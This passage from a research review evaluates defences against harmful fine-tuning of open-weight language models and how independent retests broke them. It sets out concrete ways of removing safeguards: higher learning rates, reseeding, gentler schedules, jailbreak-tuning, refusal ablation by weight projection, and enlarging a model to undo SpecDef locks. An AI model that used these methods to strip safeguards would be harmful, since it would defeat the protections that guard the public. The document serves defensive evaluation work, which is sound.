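| Ordinary training | 52.3 | 76.7 | 79.0 | 80.2 | 73.5 |
| Vaccine | 44.8 | 80.2 | 80.0 | 81.9 | 73.7 |
| RepNoise | 42.4 | 79.2 | 79.5 | 82.6 | 72.3 |
| LDIFS | 51.7 | 67.7 | 68.8 | 71.8 | 66.5 |
| Lisa | 53.0 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 72.1 | 63.8 |
| Antidote | 52.9 | 61.2 | 61.2 | 64.5 | 60.9 |

Vaccine lowered the harmful score by five to seven points in the four earlier experiments with SST2 at p = 0.1, but raised it by one point here. Vaccine and RepNoise still helped when the data were clean, by 7.5 and 9.9 points respectively, but neither helped once 5% of the examples were harmful.

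The size of the upload is probably not the main reason. Huang and colleagues also tried uploads of only 100 examples, 20 of them harmful, at the same learning rate. The harmful score was 65.5 with ordinary training, 66.4 with Vaccine and 66.5 with RepNoise. Other details, such as the size of the LoRA matrices, also differ from the common test bed, so the higher learning rate may not explain all of the change.

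LDIFS, Lisa and Antidote still lowered the average, by between 7 and 13 points. In all three, the provider intervenes during or after the customer's run. The two alignment-stage defences, which rely only on the starting weights, had essentially no effect. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use them on released models, because an attacker would simply leave out the other defences in the table.

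A provider could try to avoid the problem by keeping the learning rate low. Huang and colleagues object that some customers' tasks need a higher rate or more epochs to reach good accuracy. The provider therefore has to find settings that are high enough for the task and low enough for safety. This is easy for SST2, where a rate of 1e-5 is enough.

### What limits an attacker's learning rate

An attacker cannot raise the learning rate for ever, because training eventually becomes unstable. The limit comes from curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Take a model with two weights and the loss

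½(a·x² + b·y²),

where x is the remaining distance to harmful behaviour and y is the distance from the best value of some other weight. The constants a and b are the curvatures in the two directions. A step of gradient descent multiplies x by (1 − ηa) and y by (1 − ηb).

With a = 1 and η = 0.01, x shrinks by 1% a step, as in the undefended model above. A defence that flattens the harmful direction to a = 0.1 slows this to 0.1%. The attacker can restore the original speed by raising η to 0.1, provided that y remains stable. This works if b = 5, because each step halves y. But if b = 100, each step multiplies y by −9, which soon ruins the model. Training is then stable only for η below 2/100 = 0.02. At that limit x shrinks by 0.2% a step, and the attack takes about 1,150 steps.

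To keep the attack slow, then, a defender needs something else in the model to be steep. Rosati and colleagues build a general argument on this. Let L be the model's largest curvature. For well-behaved losses, the number of steps k that guarantees a loss within ε of the minimum is, for the best method that uses only gradients,

k ≥ √(2L‖θ₀ − θ*‖²/ε) − 1,

where θ* is the set of weights that the attacker wants to reach. If L becomes 100 times as large, the guarantee requires about ten times as many steps. It is a worst-case formula, so a particular attack may need fewer.

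Increasing the distance ‖θ₀ − θ*‖ in the formula would also help a defender, but fine-tuning usually needs only a small change to a pre-trained model, and Rosati and colleagues report that attempts to lengthen the distance have been ineffective. A defender could also try to trap the attacker's training in a region where the loss is high and every small step raises it. Such traps are rare in large networks and hard to find, and training with some added randomness can escape them, so the remaining option is to change the curvature.

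Existing defences do not seem to increase it. The researchers examined several defended models, including RepNoise and TAR, and found that their weight matrices stretched inputs about as much as those of an undefended model. They suspect that these methods flatten the loss along the directions that matter for the harmful data, like the change from a = 1 to a = 0.1 in the example. This would explain why the defences work at low learning rates and fail at higher ones.

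### Locks on training

SpecDef, the method that Rosati and colleagues propose, makes a model's output extremely sensitive to small changes in some of its weights, without changing the output itself. For example, two layers that multiply by 20,000 and then by 0.0001 give the same result as one layer that multiplies by 2. But if training moves the 0.0001 to 0.0002, the output doubles, whereas adding 0.0001 to the original 2 would hardly matter. SpecDef similarly scales up the directions in which a weight matrix stretches its inputs most, and inserts a layer that compensates.

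An attacker who trains such a model at an ordinary learning rate wrecks it. Lowering the rate enough to avoid this may make the updates too small to have any effect, because many language models fail to learn at rates below about 1e-6.

In the main test, Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to five randomly chosen layers of Llama-3.1-8B, with a multiplier of one million, and trained the model on harmful BeaverTails data at five learning rates from 1e-6 to 3e-5. Every run had diverged by the first check, at ten steps. The researchers counted a run as diverged when perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, had doubled. Before training, the modified model's scores on standard benchmarks stayed within about a point of the original's, even with much larger multipliers. A multiplier that is too small can help the attacker, because it increases the gradients without making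 training unstable.

SpecDef blocks all training, harmless or not. *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, by Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, presents this as the purpose of an earlier version, which aims to make training too slow and unstable to succeed on any task. By the standards of hosted fine-tuning, it would have no stability, because customers could not train the model to do anything new. A fine-tuning service has no use for such a lock anyway. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control* excludes defences that need control of training, on the ground that a party with such control does not have to manipulate curvature. Its example is Vaccine, although Vaccine changes only the alignment stage. A developer who locks open weights this way gives up one of the main reasons for releasing them, which is to let others adapt the model.

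The lock is not secure either. Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker who understands it can restore fast training by making the model larger, and that the resources this takes grow only linearly with model size. On a model with 360 million parameters, undoing a multiplier of 100,000 required about four times as many parameters as the original, and undoing a multiplier a hundred times larger, ten million, required only about ten times as many. At the strongest setting, a training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. They conclude that controlling the speed of training cannot provide a security guarantee for open weights.

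Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues also note in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* that an attacker who can see all the weights can reverse simple structural locks. Their own method is meant to exploit the difference between running a model and training it.

The paper on spectral deformation compares training locks to digital rights management, the technical protection on films and music, and discusses the laws against circumventing it. A lock that experts can break might still be useful if breaking it were illegal. Such a law would probably influence companies, which have lawyers and something to lose, but it would do less to stop an anonymous person from uploading an unlocked copy.

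### Average harm and the single tampered copy

A hosting provider and a developer of open weights also want different things from a defence. Suppose 1,000 of a service's customers upload some harmful data, and half of their models would become unsafe without a defence. A defence that lowers the rate to 5% prevents 450 unsafe models. The 50 that still become unsafe remain on the provider's servers, where tests or output monitoring may catch them, and each mainly serves the customer who uploaded the data. Lowering the average harmful score is therefore a sensible aim for the provider.

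Now suppose that an attacker has the weights and that each attempt to break the same defence has a 5% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 45 succeeds is

1 − 0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 0.90.

In practice, the attempts would not be independent. Every setting might fail for the same reason, which would help the defender, but the attacker can learn from each failure and choose better settings. Nobody limits the number of attempts, and the attacker loses only the money spent on computing when one fails.

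After one attack succeeds, anyone can download the tampered copy and use it without doing any training, so the 44 failures make no difference to them. The useful measure of a defence for released weights is therefore how harmful the best attack within a stated budget can make the model while keeping it capable enough that someone would want to use it.

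## Tests of alignment-stage defences with full weight access

Measuring how harmful the best attack can make a released model requires trying many attacks and keeping the most successful one. Designers of defences rarely do this, and many of the scores in their papers come from a single run at settings they chose. Other researchers have since attacked several alignment-stage defences with full access to the weights, and most of the reported protection disappeared.

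### Retests of RepNoise and TAR

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) attacked RepNoise and TAR, using the defended models that the developers of each defence had published. They chose these defences partly because both papers clearly define the attacker as someone who fine-tunes the model but does not edit the weights in other ways. The retests therefore used only fine-tuning attacks.

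Rosati and colleagues reported that a RepNoise model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on as many as 10,000 harmful examples. Tamirisa and colleagues claimed that TAR withstood up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, and they tested it against 28 attacks in the version of their paper that Qi and colleagues examined.

A claim that a defence is durable means little without a description of the attacker. Qi and colleagues compare such claims to the ratings of safes, where a TL-15 label certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. They found that a test of a defended model can mislead if it uses only one random seed, weak training code, too few training settings or a single prompt format, or if it misses side effects.

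### Random seeds and training code

The original RepNoise test always used the training examples in the same order, so repeating it gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples, kept everything else the same and ran each attack five times. At the two higher learning rates, the most successful of the five runs made the RepNoise model about as harmful as an undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat after the same attack. This matters because an attacker can also reshuffle the data and try again. The published scores lay within the range of the new ones, so Rosati and colleagues had reported their results correctly.

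TAR had the same weakness. Before any attack, the TAR model answered about 25% of the WMDP biosecurity questions correctly, the rate expected from guessing, while the undefended model scored about 71%. In the original tests, two of three attacks failed completely and the third raised accuracy to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times with different random seeds, and the best run of each exceeded 60%.

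The training code also affected the results. The code in the original attack on RepNoise computed the loss on every token, including the questions and the padding that fills out short examples, so part of each update trained the model to predict tokens that are no use to an attacker. Qi and colleagues repeated the attack with the same settings and a widely used public training library. The attack succeeded more consistently and left the defended model as vulnerable as the undefended one. The same library also made attacks on TAR more reliable.

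They also found that 75.3% of the questions in the RepNoise test set had appeared in the data for the defence and the attack. After they separated the sets, using 4,986 new attack examples and 699 new test questions, there was still no significant difference between the models with and without RepNoise.

### Training settings and prompt format

One of the published attacks on TAR worked on some runs and failed on others. Qi and colleagues made it reliable by changing the learning-rate schedule so that training started more gently, which required no noticeable extra computation. They had found that the TAR model's gradients were enormous in the first few steps of an attack, and they suspect that this caused large, unintended weight changes that broke the model before it could relearn anything. If they are right, TAR protected the model largely by making early training unstable, as SpecDef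 does on purpose, and instability is much easier to get around than missing knowledge.

Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves reported that LoRA training largely broke TAR. But only 2 of their 28 attacks used LoRA, and their main table gave an average over all 28. Suppose the two LoRA attacks restored accuracy to 65% and the other 26 left it at 30%. The average would be 32.5%, which would make the defence look successful. In addition, 20 of the 28 attacks used the same kind of training on the same biology text and differed only in their settings.

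Changing the format of the questions recovered some of the hidden knowledge from the first published TAR model without any fine-tuning. The model's accuracy was no better than guessing in the standard WMDP format. It rose above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions into Llama 3's normal chat format and had people or GPT-4o identify the chosen option in the model's free-form answers.

Tamirisa and colleagues had meanwhile found that the data meant to preserve the model's other abilities mistakenly included many biology texts. They removed these texts and released a second version, which stayed between 24% and 28% across four prompt formats. Qi and colleagues used this version for the fine-tuning attacks above.

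### Side effects

Both versions of TAR had lost a great deal of ability that the original evaluation did not measure. The first four rows of the table give percentage scores on tests of ability, where higher is better, and the last two give the percentage of harmful requests the model complied with, where lower is better.

| Test | Undefended | First TAR version | Second TAR version |
|---|---|---|---|
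| MMLU, general knowledge | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| BBH, difficult reasoning tasks | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval, programming | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| SORRY-Bench, harmful requests | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| HEx-PHI, harmful requests | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

MMLU understates the damage because it only compares the probabilities of four answer letters, so a model can score fairly well without being able to write a sentence. On tasks that required writing, the TAR models often produced nonsense. When asked what microbiology is, the second version returned a string of unrelated word fragments in several languages.

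The last two rows show that training the model to hide its knowledge of biological weapons also made it more willing to comply with other harmful requests, perhaps because the new training undid some of its earlier refusal training.

### Signs that the knowledge remained

RepNoise and TAR both aim to remove information from the model. Qi and colleagues argue that training on unrelated data could not restore information that had been removed. Yet training on 100 harmless examples restored much of the RepNoise model's tendency to answer harmful questions. One set of examples consisted of the obedient-agent conversations from the 2023 work, and another came from Alpaca.

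Training the TAR model on the ordinary biology text that the defence was meant to leave alone largely restored its accuracy on the biosecurity questions. This is weaker evidence that the hazardous knowledge was still there, since ordinary biology overlaps with the hazardous kind and the model may have learned some answers afresh. However, with some settings and random seeds, training on biology text also restored accuracy in chemical security and cybersecurity, which is hard to explain unless the model still had that knowledge.

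### The defenders' side

Some of these weaknesses were already public. Rosati and colleagues had warned that high learning rates could break RepNoise, and Tamirisa and colleagues had reported the LoRA result. Qi and colleagues consulted both teams to check that they had set up the defences correctly. They also concede that the defences may make attacks harder in some cases and that later versions may do better.

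In their survey, Huang and colleagues call this work's conclusions "very controversial" and mention many discussions in the research community, but they give no reasons. They designed the defences Vaccine and Booster, so they are not neutral, but their group had also noticed that TAR models collapse.

The published results fell within the range of the new ones, so there is little room to dispute the measurements. It is probably more reasonable to object to the standard, because judging a defence by the best of several attacks is severe. A defence that stops four attempts out of five offers some protection against an attacker who tries once. But both original papers were about released weights, and an attacker who holds the weights can easily repeat these attacks.

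### How TamperBench searches for attacks

The retests covered two defences. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides a common test for many more. Its main experiment used 21 open-weight models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families, with up to eight billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other groups had defended and published, including one defended with TAR.

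Each model faced nine attacks:

- three that train on harmful questions and answers: with all the weights, with LoRA, or in French translation
- three forms of jailbreak-tuning, which adds wording of the kind that tricks models into complying to the harmful training examples
- two that train on harmless book text, with all the weights or with LoRA
- one that alters the embeddings of the prompt while the model runs and leaves the weights alone.

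For each of the eight fine-tuning attacks, an automatic search ran 40 trials on every model, about 6,700 in total. The search varied the learning rate and its schedule, the number of steps (up to 1,024), the prompt format and, for LoRA, the size of the added matrices. The embedding attack takes seven to eight times as much computation, so Hossain and colleagues ran it at fixed settings.

The answers were graded with StrongREJECT, which scores from 0 to 1 how fully and usefully a model complies with harmful requests. Refusals score low, as do answers that comply but give vague or unconvincing information.

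Hossain and colleagues discarded every trial that lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, by more than 10%, because a compliant model is of little use to an attacker if it has lost its other abilities. They then took the highest StrongREJECT score among the remaining trials. The limit is relative, so a model that starts at 45% can fall to 40.5%. Without the limit, the search selected a version of Qwen3-8B whose accuracy had dropped from 59% to 18%. Taking the highest of 40 noisy scores probably exaggerates the harm a little, but it does so for both defended and undefended models.

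### Results for the 21 models

Every model had a worst-case score above 0.74, and undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters had worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84. Plain harmful training, a simpler method, was almost as effective, at 0.82 when it updated all the weights and 0.81 with LoRA.

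A lower score does not always mean that a model resisted. The smallest Qwen3 base model, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 0.76 over the malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for the largest one tested. But the two refused about equally often (12% and 10%). The smaller model scored lower mainly because its harmful answers were less detailed and convincing.

Most of the five published defences made little difference. CRL, which trains the model to group its internal representations of harmful prompts together, had a worst-case score of 0.87, compared with 0.88 for undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It helped more against accidental damage, averaging 0.26 after training on harmless book text, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model.

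TAR was the exception, lowering the worst-case score by 0.12. After attack, the model refused 38% of harmful prompts on average, compared with 10% without a defence. The benefit was larger under a second automatic grader, where the average score over the malicious attacks was 0.41 with TAR and 0.76 without a defence.

However, the TAR model's MMLU-Pro score was 0.18 before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of the loss came from answers that gave the text of an option without the required letter, but a more lenient grader raised the score only to 0.24. The low starting score also means that chance alone could have disqualified some successful attacks on TAR, because ten per cent of 0.18 is about ten of the 560 questions that Hossain and colleagues used.

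### Seven defences on three base models

Published models exist for only a few defences. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B themselves, mostly with the designers' default settings. This produced another 21 models, which they attacked in the same way.

Booster, CRL, SDD and RSN-Tune (which trains only neurons that respond to harmful questions) changed the average score over malicious attacks by no more than 0.04 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR reduced the average score from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

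T-Vaccine and CTRL (which rewrites training text to make it more predictable) lowered the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09, below the 0.10 expected from guessing. The average score after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70. These figures are not entirely fair to either method. Ordinary fine-tuning on CTRL's training data did just as much damage, so the data or settings may have caused CTRL's drop. Liu and colleagues had measured T-Vaccine's usefulness only after a customer fine-tuned the model, and may not have intended the model for general use before then.

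A defence could also perform poorly because it was reproduced incorrectly. Hossain and colleagues checked for this by repeating easier tests. On Llama-2-7B, Booster lowered the StrongREJECT score after a LoRA attack from 0.18 to 0.03, and T-Vaccine did better than in its original paper. SDD resisted training on ten harmful examples. RSN-Tune showed no benefit, even with its designers' own code. Most of the reproductions therefore seem to work under mild conditions.

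### One defended model under a weak and a strong attack

Researchers had designed several of these defences for weaker attackers, and default settings may not suit a new model. Hossain and colleagues dealt with both points in a paired experiment:

1. On each undefended model, they searched for the most effective weak attack, a LoRA run of at most 64 steps on data that were 2% harmful.
2. They tuned the defence's settings to give the lowest StrongREJECT score after that attack.
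3. They searched again for the best weak attack on the tuned model, and separately for the best strong one, the harmful LoRA attack from the main test.

They did this for Booster and for a simplified TAR that simulates one step of an attack instead of 64.

| Model | Defence | Weak attack, before the improvement | Weak attack, tuned defence | Strong attack, tuned defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Booster | 0.56 | 0.07 | at least 0.82 |
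| Llama-3-8B | Booster | 0.56 | 0.41 | at least 0.82 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Simplified TAR | 0.39 | 0.22 | at least 0.82 |

(The description of the experiment leaves open whether the scores in the third column come from undefended models or from the defences at their default settings.)

The most striking result is for Booster on Qwen3-8B, where the same defended weights scored 0.07 after the weak attack and at least 0.82 after the strong one. A developer who ran only the weak test would have had good reason to think the defence worked, yet anyone who downloaded the model could have removed its safeguards. The low score is still evidence in Booster's favour, because the attack search started afresh against the tuned model and found nothing better.

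Booster's benefit varied greatly between models, though. On Llama-3-8B, it left a score of 0.41 even after the weak attack. It also reduced ability somewhat. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, tuning shrank the drop in MMLU-Pro score from 14 points to 8, which is still nearly a fifth of the model's score. The benchmark's rules would exclude an attack that did this much damage.

The experiment has two other limitations. The strong attack uses both more steps and a larger share of harmful data, so the results do not show which of these defeats the defence. Hossain and colleagues tuned the defences only against the weak attack. Tuning against the strong one might have produced a somewhat better score, perhaps with a larger loss of ability.

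### How well the weak attack represents a hosted service

Like a hosted run, the weak attack has a fixed limit on training and a small share of harmful data. A 2% share is realistic for a provider that screens uploads. At the error rates given earlier, the BeaverTails classifier would reduce the harmful share of an upload from 20% to about 2%.

But 64 steps is a very short run. With batches of 16, the model trains on about 1,000 examples, of which about 20 are harmful. In the common test bed, a customer's run lasts 4,000 steps, and the model trains on a harmful example 2,000 times. A paying customer may well need a run that long, and the score of 0.07 does not show that Booster would still work after it.

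The weak attack is harsher than a hosted run in one respect, because its search could choose the learning rate, which a provider can set or at least limit. In its original tests, Booster kept the harmful score at 8.3 through 2,000 steps with 10% harmful data, at a low learning rate that the researchers chose on the provider's behalf. A service that combined screening with a low learning rate would therefore face an easier problem than either test suggests.

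The weak attack also has no customer task. Hossain and colleagues measured general ability after the attack but not fine-tune accuracy, so their experiment cannot show whether the tuned models would still learn what a customer wanted. The experiment also leaves out the checks a provider can make after training. It is a fair test only of whether Booster can add protection when training is short and mostly clean.

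### Claimed and independently measured resistance

According to a 2025 review led by Stephen Casper, papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, but in tests by other groups the best defences last only several hundred. Hossain and colleagues, who include Casper, cite this review. The difference between weak and strong attacks probably explains much of the disagreement.

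TAR fits this description. Its designers claimed that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but the retests that broke it ran for 1,000. This agrees with the designers' own finding that protection held consistently for only about 500 steps.

The number of steps is a poor measure of resistance by itself. Suppose one group trains for 5,000 steps on data that are 2% harmful, and another trains for 100 steps on purely harmful data with the same batch size. Both models see the same number of harmful examples, but the first group can report resistance to 50 times as many steps. The learning rate also matters, as the tests of RepNoise at several rates showed. A claim about steps is meaningful only if the paper also reports the data, the batch size, the range of learning rates and the number of attempts the attacker made.

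### TamperTest's measure of resistance

Testing a model only at the end of an attack can also hide how long it resisted. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, propose a score that covers the whole run. After every 100 steps they measure safety, defined as 1 minus accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions, and capability, the average accuracy on three general tests. The tamper resistance integral is

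TRI = ∫ Safety(t) · Capability(t) dt,

taken over the length of the attack. The published scores are all below 1, so the integral has evidently been divided by the number of steps.

Suppose two models have a constant capability of 0.6, and an attack lowers the safety of each from 0.75 to 0.3. The first model's safety stays at 0.75 for 400 of the 500 steps, and the second's for only 50. Both end with the same safety and capability, but the first has a TRI of 0.40 and the second 0.21. Because TRI multiplies safety by capability, a model cannot get a high score by refusing to do anything useful.

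Dahlgren and Muhamed tested eleven models for 500 steps. Llama 3 8B had a TRI of 0.321 with latent adversarial training, which perturbs the model's hidden states during safety training. It scored 0.297 with representation rerouting, which disrupts its representations of harmful content. The slightly newer Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316 with no defence. Each test used only 100 questions, so these differences are too small to rank the methods.

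TAR came last, at 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the text. Its average safety was 0.917, but its average capability was 0.144. A safety value of 0.917 means the model answered about 8% of the biosecurity questions correctly, while guessing would give 25%. The model was probably failing to give usable answers, so its high safety value is weak evidence about its biosecurity knowledge.

The integral has drawbacks as a measure for judging released weights. Nobody had removed hazardous knowledge from the undefended models, so their scores mostly reflect how their general knowledge compares with their knowledge of biology, not their resistance to an attack. Averaging over the run also gives credit for every step at which the model was still safe, but an attacker can save the model at any step and keep the most harmful version that still works. The integral is better for estimating how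 much training an attacker needs than how dangerous the resulting model could be.

### Larger models and other safeguards

Most of these results come from models with at most eight billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest open-weight models have. Hossain and colleagues ran a few preliminary attacks on larger models, with 30 trials each. Harmful LoRA training gave a StrongREJECT score of 0.86 on Qwen3-32B and 0.93 on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 on the eight-billion-parameter models of the same families. Size alone did not protect the larger models, but none of them had an added defence, so some defences may work better at that scale.

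TamperBench's experiments also measure only refusal. They do not test models whose developers filtered hazardous knowledge out of the pre-training data. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that safeguards against fine-tuning can also fail without any fine-tuning.

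## What a developer can do before releasing weights

A developer has to put any protections in place before releasing the weights. It can keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so an attacker has less to recover. It can also strip the safeguards from its own model, measure what the model can then do, and use the result to decide whether to release it. Alignment-stage defences may still be worth adding if they make attacks require more resources, but that claim needs evidence about what attackers actually have to spend in money, compute and time.

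### Leaving knowledge out of the model

Refusal training leaves most of a model's harmful knowledge in the weights, so fine-tuning on a few dozen examples of compliance can make the model answer harmful requests on many subjects at once. If the model never learned the facts, the same examples would make it comply but give wrong answers. To get correct answers, the attacker would also have to find text containing the missing knowledge and train the model on enough of it.

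O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text about dangerous biology. Their filter has two stages:

1. A word search looks for terms from a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data.
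2. A small classifier reads the flagged documents and removes those it judges hazardous.

The strictest version skips the classifier and removes every flagged document, about 8% of the pre-training set. Even with the classifier, filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best existing post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the filtered models' hazardous knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. The researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology in the filtered models.

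These were fairly weak models without chat training, and the unfiltered one answered only about half of the WMDP biosecurity questions correctly. All the attacks used the same learning rate, 2e-5, so a wider search might have found a faster attack.

### What filtering does not prevent

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models the abstract that contained each answer, and the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and the abstracts. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document with a search tool may not need the model. But the model could still help that person if the document is hard to understand and the model can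 explain it.

Filtering also does little about harms that need no special knowledge, such as abusive messages, which a model can write with the same language skills it uses for polite ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested another group's models, trained on data filtered to remove toxic and otherwise harmful text, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether filtering can limit offensive hacking skills that are closely tied to defensive ones.

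Filtering can also fail in biology, where it should work best. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the pre-training data for its open-weight model gpt-oss and roughly halved the weight of several biology datasets. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that gpt-oss still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. Halving the amount of biology text probably leaves a large model with plenty to learn from.

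### Retests of filtering in 2026

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at predicting them and hardly affected the rest, and the effect grew with model size. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance, and for the largest model, with three billion parameters, the computing time cost between $47 and $79. They also estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100, provided the attacker has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a language model.

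Filtering training data might work better when combined with active suppression. O'Brien and colleagues had tried adding false biology texts to the training data, without convincing benefit. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) instead removed medical text from the training data and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step that made some of the removed documents less probable. They measured how much medical text an attacker needed to fine-tune on before the model predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives results for their largest model, which has about one billion parameters. General loss is relative to the unfiltered model, and lower is better.

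| Method | Change in general loss | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | −0.02 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering individual tokens | +0.06 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | +0.06 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pre-training | +0.01 | 2.09 million |

Suppression made the attack about 20 times as long, and its advantage over filtering alone grew with model size. Two million tokens is still very little training. It would take about 64 steps at O'Brien and colleagues' batch size, compared with about three to undo the document filter alone.

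The gap between three steps and 10,000 probably comes largely from the use of different measures. A model gets better at predicting medical papers as soon as it picks up their vocabulary and style, whereas the questions in *Deep Ignorance* require particular facts. The models in *DETER* are also much smaller. Filtering still has the best evidence of any safeguard for released weights, but neither retest supports treating it as permanent.

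### Measuring the safety gap

A developer can also assume that the safeguards will fail. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, provide software that removes a model's safeguards and compares its dangerous capabilities before and after. They estimate

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance.

A model's score is its accuracy multiplied by its compliance. Accuracy is the share of WMDP questions the model answers correctly, and compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests it agrees to help with. The safety gap is the increase in this score when the safeguards are removed. A model with 85% accuracy scores about 0.04 if it complies with 5% of requests and 0.81 if it complies with 95%.

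The toolkit can fine-tune the model on 51 harmful examples or use refusal ablation, which needs no training. Refusal ablation compares the model's average internal activations on harmful and harmless prompts and takes the difference as a refusal direction r. It then changes each weight matrix W to

W′ = W − r rᵀW/‖r‖²,

so that the model can no longer write anything along r. If r = (1, 0), this sets the first row of W to zero and leaves the second alone.

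Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, and removing the safeguards raised this to as much as 95%. Accuracy hardly changed, which supports the view that refusal training hides knowledge without removing it. Larger models knew more, so the safety gap (the difference in dangerous capability with and without safeguards) grew with size. Removing the safeguards by fine-tuning made answers to harmless questions noticeably worse, but refusal ablation did not.

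The product is only a rough guide. A fully compliant model that guessed on every WMDP question would still score about 0.25, and a model that answers these proxy questions well may be less able to help with a real weapon than its score suggests.

### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning study

Removing a model's refusals shows what it already knows, but an attacker might also teach it more. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues tried to make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but who could not train such a model from scratch.

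They first used reinforcement learning to reward compliance, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing general ability. For biology, they then trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols with deliberate mistakes for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles.

On a biology test about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused, while the fine-tuned model beat the human expert baseline. A developer who tested only the released version would have missed this ability. The fine-tuned model still fell short of experts at debugging laboratory protocols.

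The researchers compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. Overall, it did slightly better than other open-weight models. The extra cybersecurity training made little difference, perhaps because gpt-oss had never refused those tasks and already had extensive training in using tools.

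Wallace and colleagues did not give the other open models the same worst-case training, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added. They may also have underestimated what a determined attacker could do, because they used small specialist datasets and fairly simple tools.

### Release, delay or host

These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. In this reasoning, the developer compares the stripped model with a fixed limit on acceptable danger and with the models attackers can already download. If the stripped model is well below the limit and adds little to existing models, release is easier to defend. If a model is safe only while its refusals work, the developer can host it instead and keep the controls that release would remove.

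*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, sorts models into three risk zones. It allows full release only if the risk is acceptable even for uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned versions. A model with higher but tolerable risk gets staged or restricted access, which can include hosting, and a model that crosses a red line stays unreleased until the developer has evaluated it again. Z.AI gave GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners, then offered hosted access to a wider group, and later released the weights.

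Delaying a release can make it safer if defenders use the time to prepare. With early access to a model that finds software flaws, they might patch their systems before attackers get the model. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) recommends widening access in stages for this reason. The company also ran a worst-case fine-tuning study on its Inkling models and concluded that releasing them was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

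If developers compare each model only with its predecessors, small increases can add up over successive releases, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. If a rule let developers release any model that scores no more than three points above the best open one, five releases in a row could raise the best score by 15 points without breaking the rule. Developers therefore also need a fixed limit on the score.

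### What a defence costs the attacker

Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a practical defence can only hope to make this onerous. To show that it does, a developer would have to compare the cheapest successful attack on the defended model with the cheapest on an undefended copy. The comparison should cover:

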